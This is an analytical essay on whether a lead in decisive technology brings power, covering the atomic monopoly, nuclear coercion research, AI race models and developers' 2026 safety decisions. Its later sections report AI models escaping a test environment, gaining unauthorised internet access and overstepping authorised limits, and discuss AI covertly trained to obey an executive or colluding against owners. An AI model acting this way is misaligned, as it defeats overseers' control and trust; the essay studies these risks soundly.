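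James Byrnes, President Truman's Secretary of State, expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. In September 1945 he went to a foreign ministers' conference in London with "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket", as the Secretary of War wrote in his diary. His aims included changes to the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that Byrnes told Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling continued. Molotov made dismissive jokes of his own. The conference ended with little progress, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, according to a US Department of Energy history on OSTI.

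Washington had more success with Britain, its ally. During the war Britain had obtained a veto over American use of atomic weapons and an equal share of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. It gave up both in December 1947 in return for a promise of technical help with peaceful atomic energy. But Britain also needed American economic aid, so the bomb was not Washington's only source of leverage.

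The hardest test came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin. More than two million people lived there, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States sent three squadrons of B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to bases in England. American Foreign Relations leaves open whether these aircraft could carry atomic bombs. On 14 July the Soviets refused to lift the blockade, and they maintained it until May 1949.

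The Western powers held on to the city by flying in supplies. EBSCO's *Berlin Airlift of 1948 Begins* notes that the Soviets could have stopped the flights only by shooting down aircraft, which would almost certainly have meant war with the United States. They never did, perhaps partly because they feared atomic attack. The atomic monopoly didn't prevent the blockade or end it quickly, but it may have kept the Soviets from going further.

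The American arsenal was also small during the atomic monopoly. The military history site Weapons and Warfare puts it at about 50 bombs in late 1948, with 60 bombers modified to carry them. Those bombers needed five to six days to leave their base in New Mexico, load the bombs at another site and reach a forward base for the attack.

### Do nuclear threats work?

The economist Thomas Schelling called threats "compellent" if they are meant to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw from a territory. A deterrent threat is meant to keep an opponent from acting. Byrnes was attempting compellence. The bombers in England are harder to classify, but Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, count them as deterrence.

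*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that nuclear weapons are uniquely poor tools of compellence. Its data set covers 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Because some threats came from several states at once, the data set contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counted as a success if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The 1990 American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait therefore counts as a failure, even though the United States won the war that followed.

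*Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, gives these success rates:

| Comparison | Challenger with the nuclear advantage | Challenger without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear challenger against any target | 20% | 32% |
| Nuclear challenger against a non-nuclear target | 16% | 33% |
| First comparison, adjusted for stakes, conventional forces and other factors | 29% | 41% |

The adjusted difference is not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that nuclear weapons had no measurable effect on whether threats worked than that they made threats less effective.

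Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this mainly by how little a state would gain, and how much it would lose, by carrying out the threat. A nuclear strike can destroy a city but can't capture one intact or free a hostage, and any state that launched one to win a territorial dispute could expect sanctions and new enemies. Targets know this, so they can refuse to give in. North Korea kept the crew of the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 despite American threats, and Iran kept its American hostages in 1979.

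Matthew Kroenig, who studies nuclear strategy at Georgetown University, reached the opposite conclusion. He argues that a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one during a crisis, and its opponent is more likely to back down. His 2013 article, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examines 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and finds that the side with the larger arsenal won more often. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later analysis of 52 such pairs, estimates that states with larger arsenals were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

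Kroenig (2013) also attacked his opponents' data in a blog debate. Some of their models imply that weaker states coerce more successfully than strong ones, which he called bizarre and took as a sign that the coding was wrong. Sechser and Fuhrmann make a similar complaint about the database he used, in which about 85 per cent of the crises contain no coercive threat. The database counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington made no demand of Moscow.

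A more basic problem is that success rates don't account for how much a state demands. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva illustrates this with invented numbers. If strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and targets accept half the demands of each, the success rates are identical but the strong states get three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann did check whether nuclear states made demands that were harder to win, and found that only 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 per cent for the others. But this is a crude measure of how much a state demands, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

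Downes and Glaser think both camps have mostly counted the wrong cases, because threats by nuclear states seldom involve nuclear weapons. They find only ten compellent threats since 1945 that involved the possible use of nuclear weapons, and judge that three plausibly worked: the American threat of further atomic attacks on Japan in 1945, the American demand that Soviet missiles leave Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat in 1969 that brought China back to border talks. Ten cases are too few to support a reliable success rate. But Japan is an important addition, because Sechser and Fuhrmann's data leave out demands between states already at war. Japan's surrender was the most impressive success of nuclear coercion, if the bomb caused it, and it came in the only war in which a nuclear state had already shown it would use the bomb.

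These data sets contain little evidence about the monopoly years. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats, for instance, includes no American threat before 1964. The diplomatic record is better evidence, and it suggests that the United States got much less from its monopoly than Byrnes had hoped.

### Ding: adoption matters more than invention

The bomb had one main use, and its owner was reluctant to use it. A technology that makes a whole economy more productive could give its holder power in a different way. Jeffrey Ding, who helped devise the formula for strategic assets, examines this possibility in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

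Ding thinks the country that adopts a general-purpose technology such as electricity most widely gains more than the country that had it first. These technologies raise productivity mainly when ordinary firms in many industries learn to use them, which takes decades. Ding attributes wide adoption largely to education, especially to training large numbers of competent engineers rather than a small scientific elite. The usual account, which Ding thinks gives too much weight to invention, is that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while others struggle to catch up.

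He tests this on the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Germany would have been a better candidate if economic leadership depended on new industries and scientific achievement. German firms made around 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes, and German scientists won far more Nobel Prizes than Americans did. The Americans were ahead in using machine tools to make interchangeable parts, a method that spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. By 1907 American industry used roughly twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry. American colleges had also expanded their teaching of mechanical engineering, while Britain still relied heavily on apprenticeship.

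The timing also supports him. Electric motors supplied less than half the power in American factories before the First World War, so electricity came too late to explain most of the change. But the United States also had a huge home market, abundant raw materials and millions of immigrants, and a few historical cases can't fully separate these causes.

If AI follows the same pattern, the first country to build a very capable model will gain little unless its hospitals, factories and armed forces learn to use it. A rival with a slightly worse model and better engineers might gain more. Ding and Dafoe (2023) extended the argument to war and, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength would still depend on manufacturing and having large numbers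 of weapons such as drones.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Adoption was slow in Ding's cases because people had to find uses for the technology, retrain workers and rebuild factories. AI might do much of that work itself. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collect statements from people who believe that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will dominate all others. Their argument needs roughly five premises:

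1. AI systems learn to do most or all of the work of AI research, so the supply of human researchers no longer limits its pace.
2. Each generation of AI then speeds up work on the next, and neither a shortage of compute nor the growing difficulty of the research cancels the gain.
3. Rivals can't close the gap by copying the leader's models, and can't halt its work by sabotage or attack.
4. The leader can turn its better AI into weapons and defences that take away a rival's ability to retaliate, before the rival can respond.
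5. The AI does what its developers want.

A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when AI improves faster. Suppose a rival is three months behind. If AI capability doubles every twelve months on some scale, the leader's AI is 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, the leader's AI is 2^3, or eight, times as capable.

But steady exponential growth does not widen the ratio between leader and rival. If the doubling time stays at twelve months, the leader remains 1.2 times as capable however long the growth continues. The ratio widens only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, or if the leader improves faster than the rival does at the same stage. Amadori and colleagues describe the expected progress as "exponentially compounding" and conclude that any gap could only grow, but that conclusion requires the stronger assumption that the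 doubling time keeps shrinking.

Recent evidence bears mostly on the first two premises. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Amadori and colleagues cite its earlier finding that this length doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March lowered the scores of recent models by up to 20 per cent. This looks like the acceleration that the argument depends on, but the tasks are much tidier than real research, and an AI that can complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily speed up AI research by the same factor. Even a very good researcher also needs compute to run experiments.

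Cotra (2026) wrote in June, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for a couple of years. If AI were already widening the gaps between developers, their best models should have been drawing apart, so the runaway had not begun by then, at least not visibly to outsiders. This is weak evidence about the future, because the argument is that the gap will widen only after AI takes over most of the research.

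The evidence for the military premise is thinner. Cotra notes that AI can now find a huge range of flaws in important software, so an advantage in cyberattack is plausible, but defenders use the same abilities to find and repair those flaws. Success at coding or research tasks also doesn't show that a leader could locate every submarine carrying nuclear missiles, or would keep control of its own AI.

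### Could a rival slightly behind still deter?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first is enough to overpower a rival. They treat AI progress as a series of capability levels and suggest that the winner's advantage may depend on how many levels ahead it is, whereas people who favour a race seem to assume that there is some level at which AI defeats anyone even one level below. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose AI is at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, winning the race by a few months would give no decisive strategic advantage, and the loser could keep deterring an attack while it caught up.

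This seems right about nuclear deterrence. A country can deter an attack with a smaller arsenal than its rival's if enough of its missiles would survive to make the attack not worthwhile. The leading country would have to be confident beforehand that it could find or intercept nearly all of them. Those who think AI could provide a decisive advantage expect it to help with this through better sensors, cyberattacks on command systems and cheap interceptors built in automated factories. But a rival would be watching during the time it takes to build the factories and interceptors.

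But levels may not take equal time. If AI research accelerates sharply, a leader could go from level 15 to level 30 while its rival was still at 15, and a lead of months would create the necessary gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this an open question. They cite diminishing returns from more compute and data as a reason to expect followers to keep up, but concede that AI might offset these by finding more efficient ways to train AI. They also think that rivals could steal the leading model or attack the data centres where it runs.

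The disagreement is mostly about speed. If AI progress continues at roughly its present pace, several countries will probably have similar systems and none will be able to dominate. A decisive advantage is a serious possibility if years of progress happen within months, though the leader would still have to turn better software into physical power.

### Could a company overpower a government?

If such an advantage is possible, a company might be the first to hold it. Cotra describes two ways this could happen. In one, the company sells its AI to the government. Police forces and armies need advanced AI to defend themselves against advanced AI, and if one company is far ahead, only its product is good enough. "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", she writes. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive rather than the chain of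 command, the executive could control the government from within.

In the other, the company keeps its best AI for itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military.

Both routes depend on an acceleration large enough to leave every other AI unable to defend against the leader's. Selling to the government would also work only if nobody discovered the hidden loyalty, or if those who did kept quiet. Developing weapons in secret would require factories, materials and test sites that the authorities didn't notice. In both cases the AI would have to obey the company reliably, which Cotra doesn't take for granted. She thinks badly trained AI systems might instead cooperate with one another against their owners.

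For a company to overpower the state, the government would also have to act too late. The government's dispute with Anthropic showed that it is willing to punish a frontier developer, and it could do far more than cancel contracts, since its police can reach the company's staff and much of its computing equipment. One commenter on Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. But officials can't respond to a capability they don't know exists, so Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking that they do both.

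## Does racing make competitors less careful?

A lead of a few months in AI might bring great power, so companies and governments have a reason to hurry. Whether they also take more risks depends on how close the rivals are, how much they fear losing and what they know about each other.

### What rivalry costs

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of contests in which several rivals compete for a prize of value V. Each decides how much to spend, and neither the winner nor the losers get their money back. The contest works like a raffle in which someone who buys a quarter of the tickets has a one-in-four chance of winning.

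If one rival spends x and all the others together spend Y, that rival wins with probability x/(x + Y). It should keep spending until one more pound adds only one pound to its expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal rivals, Y is (n − 1)x, which gives:

Spending per rival = (n − 1)V/n²

Total spending = (n − 1)V/n

When two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 25, for a total of 50. With five rivals, each spends only 16 because it is less likely to win, but the total rises to 80, which is most of the prize's value. Each rival's expected profit falls from 25 to 4.

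If the losers receive half the prize's value, the rivals compete only for the other half, so total spending halves, to 25 for two rivals and 40 for five. Countries likewise have less reason to compete hard to be first if Ding is right that a country can prosper by adopting technology others invented.

Spending a lot on research is not dangerous in itself, though. A race becomes dangerous if competitors can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

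### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built this trade-off into a model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities matter:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety (s) is the level of precaution that the team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
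- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. (A lead here is a gap in capability rather than in time.) If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d, so overtaking is worth at most s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as s − d is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps the laggard from overtaking:

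Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The laggard then gains nothing by undercutting the leader, because it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to win, and it can already expect a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes no risk.

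Adding teams usually makes competitors less careful because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The model draws each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so it is twice as large with two teams as with five. A larger µ also means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. A team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution, so when µ is large a weak team can't close the gap by doing so.

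Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, µ and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know how strong any team is can't tell whether cutting a corner would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. When every team's strength is known to all, two teams of similar strength know that slightly less safety would decide the race, so each lowers its safety in response to the other.

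In the bottom row, however, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because a team that learns it is far ahead can take every precaution and still win. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the risk, since the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

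These percentages depend on the assumptions behind them. The most questionable, at least for AI, is that every precaution slows a team down. Customers want models that do as they are told, so some safety work also improves the product. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing also argue that researchers may need very capable AI to learn how to make such AI safe, in which case a slower race would also produce less safety research. But even if they are right, testing a finished model for two more months before using it still slows a team down.

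### When does it help to know a rival's progress?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that this changes the conclusion about information. They model two states and call the difference between capability and safety a state's performance. Its chance of winning is:

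1/(1 + exp(−m × lead in performance))

The number m measures the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. If m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, and the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' version.

The main results are these:

- A race in which states know nobody's capability, including their own, is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own.
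- Telling both states about each other's capability raises the risk, compared with each knowing only its own, if the race is highly decisive and enmity is high.
- If the race is less decisive, telling them lowers the risk. In the worked example, which sets enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the change comes at m = 6.

Information about the gap between rival states has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less hard, while states that discover a narrow one cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is strong only if a small improvement in performance nearly guarantees victory. When luck matters more, close rivals become much more careful, because a state that cuts corners takes on extra danger and may still lose.

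If so, rivals should be open about their progress early on and secretive near the finish. Nobody can measure decisiveness directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident scientists are, and apply this to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more certain, and American spending rose sharply. Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he and others were still worried after calculations showed this to be improbable, but the United States later went ahead with the first test. However, the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose together with confidence, and their effects can't be separated in this case.

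Their other cases have a similar weakness. They support the idea that information changes how fast states go, but they contain much less evidence about how careful the states were, which is harder to observe. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Washington that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, and no rival raced against it. Reliable information might have calmed the Americans during the supposed missile gap.

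Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides become less careful. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, and it remains exposed to the rival's mistakes. This version fits AI better, because even a developer that is behind can lose control of a model while training or testing it.

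### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

In all these models, competitors take part because winning is worth the risk to them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks) would not be worth the risk. They accept two assumptions of people who favour racing: that the first state to have superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

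They then argue that these assumptions, if true, make racing more dangerous. A rival may go to war to avoid ending up at the winner's mercy. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would also be a deadly threat to its makers if they lost control of it. The rapid progress that would make a lead decisive would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. Even if control succeeds, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's institutions.

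The usual reply is that each side still has to race in case the other does. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better for each side whatever the other does. But Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The table compares their illustrative payoffs with those Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to describe the case for racing.

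| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the trust dilemma's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because the payoff for mutual restraint is 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be 50 per cent confident, and at 2.1 it would need to be 91 per cent confident. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. It does in the sense that mutual restraint is still a stable outcome, but a state with a mild preference would need to be almost sure that its rival would hold back.

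In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give an example in which a state would build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. Their decision therefore depends as much on their beliefs about China as on their beliefs about AI. Rendall et al. think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and American planners have overestimated a rival's progress before.

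Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a less hopeful conclusion in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). If leaders think the benefits of being first exceed the risks of hurrying, they will probably speed up. If they think the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still race.

The answer therefore depends on how bad leaders think a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a numerical model in which two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and wins has none. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 when the winner takes everything. A disaster is a loss of C for both states.

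For two equally capable states in a race with a decisiveness of 10, racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The equations then give these results:

| Cost of disaster (C) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

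If decisiveness falls to 5, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a larger role for luck makes a pause easier here too. When the states are unequal, the leader can pause while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A leader ahead by 0.3 is safe enough to pause, but the laggard races unless it rates the harm from a disaster above about 3.9.

The argument for a pause therefore assumes that leaders consider a disaster much worse than losing the race. If the disaster is human extinction, it seems hard to deny that they should. But the model depends on how bad they think a disaster would be, and much of the evidence that they see it as increasingly bad comes from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which has since been revoked.

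The model also makes pausing look attractive by assuming that a pause removes all the danger and that someone still builds superintelligence safely in the end. A real pause might achieve neither. Because a racer can gain only 0.15 points by taking fewer precautions, the race is much milder than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team can drop every precaution.

### What AI developers did in 2026

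In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is very close to Armstrong and colleagues' equation, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be.

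OpenAI nonetheless twice paused frontier training, some of its most important work. In August it paused training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems during that pause, and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October.

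OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*.

These decisions are weak evidence against the models, even though the leading developers were only months apart. An 11-day pause uses up little of a lead measured in months, and a company can shelve one AI model and soon release its successor. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful that the models leave out, because they include only a disaster that hurts everyone equally. A company whose AI breaks into other people's computers can lose customers and face lawsuits well before anyone wins the race.

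Anthropic's decision in November is harder to explain as damage control. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported chief executive Dario Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that no incident caused the delay, that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the model's abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

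Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his announcement. His reason was that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, so the delay was a real sacrifice if it slowed Anthropic by that much. It probably didn't, because smaller research projects continued. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November.

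### Asking for a common speed limit

The developers' leaders have said they would go more slowly if everyone did. In September Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the major developers on something so critical. In an open letter, employees of frontier developers also asked for a coordinated slowdown.

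In November, Amodei's second essay set out five principles for federal legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

The gap between Anthropic's own waiting period and the one its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants in law gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, Freedom Bunker reports. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic thinks it would fall too far behind if it alone waited longer. But Amodei may also want the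 law to account for future models that are more dangerous than today's, and some of his critics suspect other motives. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let established companies keep out newcomers.

The calls for legislation are consistent with either a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games each side prefers mutual restraint to a race and would welcome a law that binds them both. The games differ in whether a competitor would hold back voluntarily once it expected the others to. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that a competitor would, although the delay was short and Google did not follow.

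OpenAI published figures on the perplexity of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and called on other developers to do the same so that each could see how fast the others are moving. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, sharing these figures would make a race less dangerous when luck still matters a great deal, but could make a close and decisive race more dangerous. A binding limit on speed would avoid this problem because a developer that learned its rival was close behind could not respond by speeding up.

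Congress would have to pass such a limit, and the president opposes restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's statement from September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported his position later that month. He and the executives disagree about what the United States would lose by slowing down. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use up as much as half of a six-month lead, though probably less, because people and older models would continue the research.

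## How long do secrecy and export bans keep a lead?

A leader can safely slow down only while its rivals stay behind, so the length of its lead matters. Governments and companies try to preserve a lead by keeping their methods secret or refusing to sell rivals what they need. The United States did both with the atomic bomb, and its monopoly lasted four years.

### How the atomic secrets got out

Physicists began keeping secrets about nuclear fission before any government told them to. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish evidence that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring. By the summer of 1940 a committee of American physicists was persuading journals to hold back papers on fission.

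A reader who knew the field could notice when scientists stopped publishing. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched a library in Voronezh for foreign reactions to his discovery. He found none, and saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet fission research resumed that autumn, although reports from spies in Britain probably had more influence than Flerov's letter.

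General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided the work so that most employees knew only their own part. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on KGB records and recent histories, he worried especially that Congress would learn what the project cost. He later argued that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies but were hostile to each other. Fewer than one in a thousand employees were Soviet spies, but those spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which reassured the Soviets that the FBI had not planted the design.

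The stolen design also weakened an American attempt to withhold materials. The Western allies had cornered the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. With only poorer ore, the Soviet Union would have needed more time and money to separate enough uranium for a simple bomb. But that ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the spies had shown Soviet physicists how to build a plutonium bomb.

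The US government then published much about the project itself. On 11 August 1945, five days after the attack on Hiroshima, it released an official account, the Smyth Report. Groves hoped one authorised text would settle what thousands of former employees could talk about. He left out the most technical secrets, but the historian Michael Gordin thinks the critics of publication were more right than wrong. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for their engineers.

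The Soviet Union tested a copy of the Nagasaki bomb on 29 August 1949. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimates that the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, and so that spying saved two to three years. Gordin is less sure that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything the spies sent, but he grants that it spared them much uncertainty. Holloway's figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it seems more likely than no saving at all, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Even if Holloway is right, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly only from four years to six or seven.

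### What denial did to an ally

British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos under a wartime agreement. But in August 1946, the US Atomic Energy Act prohibited sharing weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the law, later said he had not known about the wartime promises.

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the design work, and Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. American law had cut Britain off from American documents and laboratories, but Penney and his colleagues could still use what they had learned there.

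Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, and Sputnik made Washington keener on help from its allies. In July 1958 Congress changed the law to let an ally receive weapon designs if it had already made "substantial progress" on its own. The ban therefore ended for Britain once it had shown it could do without American help. By then Britain, a close ally, had spent scarce money repeating work it had partly done before.

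American officials had some reason to be nervous. Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important spies at Los Alamos, had come there with the British team, and his arrest in 1950 set back talks about renewing cooperation. But by then he had already given the Soviet Union what he knew, and the Act's restrictions on Britain had come too late to stop him.

### What a design is worth

By the 1960s much of nuclear physics was public. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designs American nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment from 1964 to 1967 to find out whether outsiders could work out the rest. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began it, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. All three had recent doctorates in physics and no experience with weapons.

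They could read anything in the open literature but no secret documents. To test an idea, they described the experiment on paper, and experienced weapons designers told them what result it would have produced. They considered the type of bomb used on Hiroshima too easy and chose the harder plutonium type. After about three person-years of work they had a detailed design, and the laboratory's experts reportedly judged that it would have worked.

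The experiment shows that secrecy about the basic design gave little protection by then. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly a country could build a bomb, because the physicists made no plutonium and machined no parts, and their imaginary tests always went as calculated. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort had gone into producing the nuclear material.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, examined that harder part in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). His subject is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the kind of uranium needed for bombs. To build centrifuges, a country needs a design, the industry to make the parts, and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully convey.

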